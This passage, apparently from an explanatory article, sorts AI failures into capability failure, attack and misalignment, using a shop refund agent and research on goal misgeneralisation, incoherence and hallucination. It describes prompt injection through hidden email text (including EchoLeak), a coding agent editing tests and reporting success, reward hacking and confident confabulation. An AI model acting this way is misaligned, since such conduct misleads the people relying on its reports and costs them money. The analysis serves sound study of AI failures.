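# When an AI failure counts as misalignment, incompetence or attack

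## What are faults, errors and failures?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, people tend to attribute it to a capability failure, an attack or misalignment. A capability failure occurs when the AI model lacks the skill or information to do the task correctly. An attack is a deliberate act by an outside party to make the system fail. Misalignment means that the model's aims or dispositions differ from what its developers or users intend, though there are competing definitions. Engineers were classifying the failures of computer systems long before conversational AI existed, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

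Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a program that reads messages and acts on them through other software, to handle returns. A customer writes that one lamp from a $400 order arrived broken. The lamp cost $40. The agent looks up the order, refunds the full $400 and sends a polite note saying the refund is on its way.

The agent may have mistaken the order total for the price of the lamp. The customer's email may have contained white text on a white background telling any AI that read it to refund the order in full. Or the company that supplied the model may have trained it on customer ratings, which left it inclined to overpay people who complain. In each case the shop's payment log contains the same entry, an order number and the figure 400. Even finding the white text would not establish the cause, since the agent might have misread the total anyway.

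The public facts about a real incident may not show which fault caused it. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let instructions hidden in an email make the assistant give away confidential data. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) could not determine from what was public which of two explanations was right. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. To investigate further, they wanted detailed logs and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. They also warn that this text does not always match the process that produced the action, so even a complete record may not settle the question.

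### How a language model becomes an agent

The shop's agent runs on a language model, a very large network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers first train the network to predict the text in an enormous number of passages, using an algorithm that adjusts the connections whenever a prediction is off. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its broad knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the next stage, post-training, into further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen some outputs and penalties weaken others. The reward may follow the preferences of human raters, or it may come from an automatic check where answers are plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody writes a rule about lamps into the model. Its response to a refund request results from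 all these adjustments, and the score that guided them is only a proxy for what the developers wanted.

To make an agent, developers surround the model with software called scaffolding, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The agent works in a loop. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) write each step as aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | g, τₜ). The model's policy π produces the next action a from the goal g and the history τ, which holds everything the agent has observed, reasoned and done. In the shop, g is "handle this return", and τ fills up with the customer's email, the order record and the replies of the payment software. Anything in τ can shift the next action, including the email. The sign ~ means that the action is drawn at random from the policy's probabilities, so the same history may lead to a different action on another run.

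### From fault to failure

The vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computing system. Two professional bodies set up a joint committee on the field's terms in 1980, and the fullest result is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a system's function as what people intend the system to do, and its service as its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying a fault means making a judgement about what caused the error.

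Suppose the lamp refund resulted from a simple misreading. The fault is the model's habit, learned in training, of taking the figure at the bottom of an order table for the price of the item. For months it does no harm, because most customers buy one thing at a time and the total is the price. Avizienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when an order with several items comes in and the agent writes "amount due: $400" in its working notes. That entry is the error, and at first it exists only inside the agent. It then spreads to the request to the payment software. When the money goes out, the service departs from what the shop wanted, and this departure is the failure.

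The chain can continue, since every system is part of a larger one. For the shop's accounts department, the agent's failure is an external fault that puts a wrong figure in the books. Whether a system has failed therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. If a clerk must approve each refund and rejects this one, the agent has failed, but the system made up of the agent and the clerk has not.

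Many errors never cause a failure. Something may overwrite the wrong figure, a check may catch it, or nobody may need it. Duan and colleagues, who adopted the 2004 definitions, found 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents working on websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help. One agent typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem a step later and returned to the airline's page. In 172 of the 725 cases, there was no identifiable point at which the agent noticed the error. The recovery rate varied a lot with the setting, and in one set of web tasks the agents recovered from only 66 of 201 errors. Mistaken refunds are probably harder to correct than most of these errors, because the agent cannot get the money back just by reopening a page.

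The fault can also lie outside the model. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data in a form that the receiving software was not written to handle. Another 21.9% came from changes in outside packages that the programs relied on. In the shop, the model might correctly request a $40 refund, but the surrounding code might pay out the order total because someone had renamed a database column. None of the three popular explanations covers this case. The sample leans towards faults outside the model, though, because it consists of bug reports and the code changes that closed them, and developers cannot fix a model's trained habits by editing a few lines of code. The study therefore gives little idea of how often the fault lies in the model.

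*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. It adopts definitions from an international vocabulary in which a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. The error can be a programmer's mistake, for example, and the fault is the flaw it leaves in the program. In the 2004 scheme, by contrast, the fault comes first and causes the error.

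### How the scheme sorts faults and failures

Avizienis and colleagues look at each fault from eight sides, with two possible answers on each.

| Viewpoint | Classes | Examples from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| When it arose | Development or use | Training examples with wrong refunds; a setting that someone changed last week |
| Where it lies | Inside or outside the system | The model's habit of reading the total; a customer's email |
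| Cause | Natural or human-made | Radiation that disturbs a memory chip; a programmer's slip |
| Medium | Hardware or software | A failing disk; a bug in the payment code |
| Objective | Malicious or not | White text planted to get money; an email that is merely unclear |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | A manager drops the limit on refunds to speed things up; a manager forgets to set one |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence | A good engineer mistypes a figure; a team that knows nothing about payments builds the system |
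| Persistence | Lasting or passing | A bug that stays until someone mends it; a network fault that hides one record for a minute |

Eight two-way choices would allow 256 combinations. The taxonomy lists 31 of them as likely, since many of the rest make no sense. Radiation, for example, has no objective, and the taxonomy does not classify malicious faults by intent or competence. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, a later set of slides by Laprie, revises the scheme by merging intent into capability, so that a fault is accidental, deliberate or due to incompetence.

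Avizienis and colleagues also call a fault solid if investigators can reproduce its activation and elusive if they cannot do so systematically. They had in mind large programs in which a bug appears only under a rare combination of conditions. Faults in a language model can also be elusive because the model's actions involve chance. Given the same email the next morning, the shop's agent may well pay $40.

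Failures can also be described from four viewpoints. The content of the service may be wrong, or its timing, or both, in which case the system either halts or behaves erratically. All users may see the same wrong service, or some may see correct service. The consequences range from minor, where the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic. And the system may or may not signal the failure. The lamp refund is a failure of content, and the loss of $360 is tolerable once but less so across ten thousand returns. It is also unsignalled, because the agent sent a confident note. If the agent had instead stopped and reported that it could not find the price of the lamp, it would still have failed to deliver the refund, but somebody could have stepped in. Conventional equipment often has a separate mechanism that checks the output and raises an alarm, but in a simple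 agent the model that got the figure wrong may be the only component able to raise one.

### When the instructions are at fault

Avizienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function, which they distinguish from the document that describes it. Suppose the shop's written policy says "If goods arrive damaged, refund the order." An agent that pays out $400 has followed the policy exactly, but the owner will still call it a failure. The fault is then in the policy itself, and is called a specification fault. People may recognise such a fault only afterwards, from its consequences, and Avizienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

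AI developers write documents of this kind to set out how their models should behave, and OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, broke it down into 405 rules and had a language model look for situations in which two rules of equal rank both apply and no answer can satisfy both. The search produced 13 candidates. The researchers confirmed five of them by hand, and the document's developers responded positively. In one of the five, a user pastes in a program that contains a syntax error, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code in return. Under one rule, the model should change only what the user asked it to change, but under another, code meant for use should typically run without syntax errors. The model breaks one of these rules whether or not it fixes the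 error, and neither more skill nor better aims would let it satisfy both.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) examined models' behaviour instead of the text. They gave dilemmas to five OpenAI models and looked for cases in which all five fell short of the Model Spec. This happened in 9.7% of the cases where the models' answers differed most and 0.7% of those where they differed little. The reasoning is that if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. This is only a useful hint about where to look. As Xie and colleagues object, models can also disagree because of their training or capability, and they will not disagree if they all resolve a contradiction the same way. The verdicts on compliance were also unreliable, since any two of the three AI judges agreed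 only about 70% of the time, and one judge was also among the five models under test.

Somebody or something has to judge whether a failure has occurred, however. Randell (2008), who co-wrote the taxonomy, calls this judge a "judgemental system", which can be anything from a detector circuit to a court of enquiry. Different judges may reach different verdicts, and a higher judge may decide that a lower one has itself failed. The shop's owner, the customer and the company that supplied the model could easily disagree about the $400. Misalignment has the same difficulty, because it too is a departure from what somebody intended.

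### Why an attack involves two faults

In the 2004 vocabulary, an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside. It can do harm only if the system has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. The white text in the customer's email therefore only partly explains the wrong refund. The vulnerability might be that the model treats sentences in an email as orders, or that the payment software accepts a refund larger than the price of the item. If a shop's software compared the two figures, the same email would still be an attack, but it wouldn't produce a wrong refund. For EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues list both the attacker's email and scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious input nor caught the confidential data on its way out.

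Avizienis and colleagues are inconsistent about whether an outside fault needs a prior vulnerability to cause an error. In their definitions they call one "necessary", but some pages later they say outside faults "usually" need one. The stricter wording is close to true by definition, since an investigator can call whatever turned out to let the harm in a vulnerability. Avizienis and colleagues themselves compare a break-in to radiation that gets through for lack of shielding.

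It matters more who made the inside fault, and usually it was not the attacker. Most vulnerabilities are ordinary development mistakes, but some are choices that developers made to save money or keep the product easy to use. An agent that handles returns has to read what customers write, and a shop that wants quick refunds may decide against a limit. So it can be true that a system was attacked and still be unclear whether its developers did their job.

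### Incompetence, and machines with aims

Avizienis and colleagues use "incompetence" only for people and organisations, although in ordinary speech an agent that cannot read an order table is incompetent too. They introduced the class because engineers tended to treat every well-meant mistake as an accident, even though some very harmful ones come from people who lack the professional competence for the job. Their example of an organisation that lacked it is the AAS, a replacement for the ageing US air traffic control system, whose development failed completely and wasted $1.5 billion. They expect that a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether incompetence was the cause. By this usage, a team that put the model in charge of payments without once testing it on an order of two items may well have committed an incompetence fault, but the model's poor reading of tables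 is not one. "Capability failure" is the safer name when the machine falls short.

A model with a leaning of its own is harder to place. The scheme separates faults with a malicious objective from those without one, but the objective is that of a developer or of the humans who interact with the system. Its possible intruders include "other systems", such as malicious software, but a virus serves the purposes of whoever wrote it. In the shop, nobody at the supplier wanted customers to get too much money. The developers chose ratings as the score for what looked like good reasons, and the model learned to buy good ratings. On the 2004 viewpoints, this is a development fault that is internal, human-made, non-malicious, lasting and in software. The model that misreads order tables gets the same description. The choice of score was a decision, so the two faults might differ in intent, but that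 would be a difference between two teams of developers and wouldn't distinguish the models themselves.

Avizienis and colleagues partly anticipated this, but they did not add a class for it. In their introduction, they predict that some challenges will arrive unexpectedly as systems outgrow our understanding, and they mention HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Even Ezell and colleagues, who designed their framework for AI agents, use one heading, "cognitive errors", both for an agent that overlooks crucial information and for one that tries to manipulate a user into buying a product when it should be finding one that meets the user's needs. They note that the term does not imply a human-like mental state.

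An engineer needs to know more than that the model has a fault, because the two models would probably respond differently to the same repair. Clearly labelling the price of each item should stop the misreading. But the model that favours keeping customers happy could already read the price, so it may go on overpaying, perhaps calling the extra a goodwill credit.

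## What makes a failure misalignment rather than incompetence?

The shop's two faulty models pay out the same $400, and the 2004 taxonomy gives them the same description. AI researchers have tried to separate such cases by asking what the system was trying to do, whether it kept its skills when the setting changed, or what it knew. A more recent proposal is to measure how often the system fails in the same way instead. These tests agree on easy cases but conflict on some ordinary ones.

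### What was the system trying to do?

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. In Christiano's example, A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. A is still aligned because it was trying to get whatever H wanted. Philosophers call this the de dicto reading. On the de re reading, A would have to be trying to get what H in fact wants, which is oranges. Christiano thinks the broader reading is also defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broader one includes many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

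By this standard, the agent that misreads the order table is aligned with the shop but bad at its job. Reading the table correctly would make it more useful but no more aligned. The agent that overpays is misaligned if it is trying to please customers at the shop's expense.

It is hard to know whether an AI is trying to do what H wants, though. Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to infer the motive from the score used in training, for example by assuming that a model trained on customer ratings must want good ratings. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are trying to maximise it. He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". It may also be meaningless to ask whether a very weak system, such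 as one that can't recognise H, is aligned. He nonetheless kept the definition, and on the podcast AXRP (2021) he called the property "intent alignment".

### Did the skill carry over to a new setting?

Other researchers start from behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to run through a video game level and collect a coin, which always lay at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right, even when that meant missing the coin. Its ability to get through the level had carried over to the new setting, but the goal of collecting coins had not. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent would have lost its skill at the game. They consider it potentially the more dangerous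 of the two, because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can bring about very bad outcomes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of machine learning. Its definition requires that, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. A capability may be something the model would do only after some tuning, while a goal is something it pursues without any.

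We can apply this definition without guessing at the model's motives, but the third condition is easy to meet because almost any behaviour fits some goal. If most orders in the shop agent's training contained a single item, "refund the price of the broken item" and "refund the figure at the bottom" led to the same payments. The order with the lamp was the first in which the payments differed, much as moving the coin separated the two goals in the game. So if a little tuning would get the agent to read the right line, the $400 refund meets all three conditions, although most people would call it a misreading. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They find it difficult to tell failures of capability from failures of goal in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers.

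One fault can also cause both capability failures and goal failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them. The estimate takes skill, because the agent has to work out how it would reach the target. An agent with delusions about what is feasible will also favour bad targets, so reducing those delusions should reduce both kinds of failure.

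### Did the system know?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers use a test that resembles a legal one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
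- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might, for example, give confident answers that survive human scrutiny but that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

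A lot depends on "knowingly", which a footnote defines broadly. It covers a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct, as well as a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good. The overpaying agent could therefore count as misaligned even if its reasoning never mentioned ratings. But if instincts count as knowledge, it is harder to explain why the habit of reading the bottom line is only a mistake. The most plausible difference is that one model has the right price available and the other does not. An engineer could begin to check this by asking each model what the lamp cost.

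The definitions also differ on whose wishes count. Christiano's refers to the operator, meaning whoever the system works for, while DeepMind's, from Shah, Irpan and colleagues, refer to the developer. If a dishonest shopkeeper tells the agent to refuse valid returns and it obeys, the agent is aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense, but under DeepMind's definitions this would be misuse.

They drew these lines because the areas need different defences. Stopping a hostile human takes different measures from stopping a hostile AI, and mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should prevent most of them. They also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. They leave mistakes out of their plan, apart from naming four measures: improving the AI's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme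 stakes, checking its actions with a separate safeguard, and releasing it in stages. They warn that the four areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might get a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) drew the line elsewhere, listing three broad risks: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. In an execution error, the assistant understood the task but did it badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine. "Misaligned goals" covered every case in which the assistant pursued the wrong objective, even through a misunderstanding, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Christiano would call that assistant aligned if it was trying to help, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues would call the deletion a mistake if the assistant didn't know it was unwanted.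 OpenAI also put obeying malicious instructions hidden in a website under misaligned goals, so an attack could fall into the same class.

That list is no longer current. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found a new list of risks: manipulation by third parties, failures originating with GPT (OpenAI's own models), and harmful instructions from users or developers. The first class covers attacks, and the second covers both misalignment and incompetence. Mowshowitz would have kept misaligned goals and execution errors separate, making four classes.

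OpenAI still uses the word "misalignment", however. Six weeks before the revision, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. So someone there still has to decide which incidents count as misalignment.

### Does it fail the same way each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a measure that requires no theory of what a model knows or wants. They give a model the same task many times and compare the results. If it keeps producing the same wrong outcome, they call the failure bias and associate it with misalignment. If the outcomes scatter, they call it variance, and the model is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no consistent goal. In symbols:

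error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Incoherence ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when all errors are inconsistent. The variance here comes from randomness in a fixed model's output and, on some tasks, from changing the worked examples in its prompt. In textbook statistics, it comes from training the model repeatedly.

In the broken lamp example, the agent could choose among four actions: refund $40, which is correct, refund $400, refuse, or send a new lamp. Each run becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for the others, so the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0). The Brier score, one of three formulas used in the study, is the squared distance between a run's list and the correct list, so a correct run scores 0 and a wrong run scores 2.

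In ten runs, agent A refunds $400 eight times and $40 twice, so its average list is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance from that average to the correct list, 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The variance is the average squared distance of the ten runs from their average, (8 × 0.08 + 2 × 1.28) ÷ 10 = 0.32. The two add up to 1.60, which is also the average score per run, since eight of the ten runs are wrong and score 2 points each.

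| Agent | $40 (correct) | $400 | Refuses | New lamp | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 wrong, 2 correct: 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.60 | 46% |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

Agents A and B are wrong equally often, but B is wrong in more ways. Agent C is by far the most reliable and also the most incoherent. Its one bad refund counts almost entirely as variance, and would even if the agent had made it deliberately. An agent that pursued a wrong goal in one run out of ten would look much like an agent that made one accidental mistake.

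Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, and usually ran each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

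On all the tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This may be partly because harder questions take longer, so the researchers split the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. I don't think this settles what causes the incoherence, though.

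On some questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument may support any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than the models.

Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In the optimiser experiment, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. This is little help to an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as sending a refund can't be repeated and averaged.

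In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing goals it wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics objected that bias is not the same as a wrong goal. In the shop example, if the agent that misreads totals and the agent that buys good ratings both pay $400 ten times out of ten, both have an incoherence of zero. The measure can't distinguish a consistent lack of ability from a consistent aim. It is also only a proportion, so a high value can occur with any amount of error. The researchers have since reworded their claims and now call the measure "error-incoherence", to make clear that it concerns only how far a model's errors agree between runs.

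Bias has two parts: the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Hägele and colleagues believe that the second gap was not a meaningful factor in their tasks, which limits what their results can show. They worry that when developers choose a poor objective, the second gap will come to dominate, because better models will close the first gap and reduce the variance as well. The shop's supplier chose a poor objective when it trained on customer ratings. Repeated runs are an easy way to check whether trying again is likely to help, but they can't establish on their own that a model is misaligned.

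### A coding agent edits the tests

Programmers write tests, small programs that check whether the main program gives the right results. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. One test expects a discounted price of $18, but the program returns $17. The agent changes the 18 in the test to 17 and reports that all tests pass.

At least three explanations fit the record of the edit. The agent may have been able to repair the program but thought the developer wanted the test updated. It may have known that the developer wanted a working program and taken the shortcut anyway. Or it may have known this but edited the test because it couldn't find the bug.

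| Criterion | Misunderstood | Took a shortcut | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive (Christiano) | Aligned, but wrong about what the developer wanted | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Retained skill (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation | Does not qualify, because the skill is missing |
| Knowledge (Shah, Irpan and colleagues) | Mistake | Misalignment | Misalignment |
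| OpenAI's 2025 list (OpenAI) | Misaligned goal | Misaligned goal | Misaligned goal |
| OpenAI's 2026 list (Mowshowitz) | Failure originating with GPT | Failure originating with GPT | Failure originating with GPT |
| Pattern (Hägele and colleagues) | Depends on repeated runs | Depends on repeated runs | Depends on repeated runs |

The criteria mostly give the same result for the shortcut. They differ on the misunderstanding, which Christiano and DeepMind excuse as an honest error and which the 2025 Model Spec counted as a wrong goal. The stuck agent is hard to classify for a different reason, because it lacked the skill to repair the program and then did something it knew the developer didn't want. If it had been better at debugging, it wouldn't have needed to make the edit, but it might still have been willing to.

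Two of the verdicts also depend on facts about training and measurement. *Goal Misgeneralization* covers models that learn a wrong goal even though the developers specified the right one. If the training system gave full marks for edited tests, the agent learned what the system rewarded, and the fault lies in the reward. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The pattern measure needs a target, and if that target is that all tests pass, an agent that edits the tests in every run has an error of zero.

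### Objections to sorting disasters this way

Some researchers doubt that such classes are useful for large disasters. Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, starts with the usual three. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome; in misalignment, the AI wanted it; and in an accident, it happened through error although those in power did not want it. She then imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy and will make his business thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys one, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. The systems eventually put all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses going.

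This future satisfies the AI's strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it came about because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse, and lawmakers may have left the choice to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes result from several parties' choices interacting, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values. This is a good argument against giving each disaster a single label, but a weaker one against the concepts themselves, since Grace uses them to explain the case. The outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment.

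In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger argues that most existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is structural, like climate change. He considers "misuse" misleading because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He also objects to "accident" because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers who should have known better. He expects reckless and negligent deployment to be the default unless governments regulate it.

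Several readers replied that people often get blamed for accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, and people blame Boeing for them. The US presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident also assigned a lot of blame. Others agreed with Krueger, noting that road safety experts are moving away from the word "accident". One reader argued that some term must distinguish an AI that kills people because its makers wanted it to from one that does so against their wishes, since newcomers tend to assume that any warning must be about the first kind. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the objection was mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

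DeepMind's division of risks partly meets this objection by giving structural risks a separate area, although it leaves them out of scope because developers find them hard to address. The older engineering vocabulary helps with the rest because it reserves "incompetence" for people and organisations, so a capability failure in a model can accompany incompetence, or worse, in the company that released it.

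Distinguishing misuse from misalignment also matters in practice because reducing one can increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not. Training the shop's agent to follow its operator more faithfully might stop the overpaid refunds, but it could also make the agent more useful to a shopkeeper who wants to cheat customers.

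## Is confabulation a kind of misalignment?

A customer asks the shop's agent when the replacement lamp will arrive. The order record contains no delivery date, but the agent says Thursday, and the lamp arrives the following Monday. The reply was a confabulation, meaning a confident false statement or invented result, which most researchers call a hallucination. The agent lacked the date, so this looks like a capability failure. But it could have said that it didn't know, and its training may explain why it guessed instead.

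### How predicting text produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

They argue that pre-training would lead to errors like this even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random falsehoods. A language model can sort the pile because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Statements with a probability above 1/|E| count as valid and the rest as errors, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. A model that sorts badly will also write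 falsehoods:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pre-training tends to make this gap small. A model that sorts no better than chance gets half the pile wrong, so by this formula nearly everything it writes on the subject will be false.

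Birthdays are hard for a model to get right because no pattern connects a name with a date, so the model has to have seen the fact, preferably more than once. Models rarely miss Einstein's birthday, which appears often in the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pre-training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The proof builds on an idea from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

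According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models fabricate more about rarer concepts. Its questions are about concepts that do not exist, so anything a model states about them as fact is invented. Models treated these made-up concepts much as they treated rare real ones.

Some false answers come from a lack of skill. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process words in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better reasoning can fix counting errors like this, but it can't supply a fact, such as someone's birthday, that was never in the training text.

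Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, contrary to a common view. A program that answers a fixed set of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. In a talk with the same title as their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the speaker said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

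### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened because most tests of language models are scored like school exams. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, even when the model is picking one of 365 dates at random. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

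GPT-5 declined to answer 13% of the questions on a Google benchmark of factual accuracy, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. It was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted and 55.7% of the full set. If it had guessed on the rest and got one in ten right, its overall score would have risen by 1.3 points, but it would also have given false answers to another 11.7% of the questions.

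Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The published figure is 2, but the formula gives 3. A model that is 60% confident should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

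| Chance of being right | Average score if a wrong answer costs nothing | Average score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |

With a 3-point penalty, GPT-5's answers on the Google benchmark would have averaged about −0.37 points per question, which is worse than if it had declined every question. But it might have declined more often if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

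Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule because they expect one more specialised hallucination test to have little influence when many other tests reward guessing. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since the tests still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

This explanation depends on developers tuning their models to do well on benchmarks, since a benchmark is not itself a training reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which developers train on a score that imitates human raters, as they often do, and the raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A plausible invention can then earn a higher score than an admission of ignorance. The paper classes this as reward hacking. There is some evidence that post-training affects how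 well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the match was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards.

### Honest error or wrong goal?

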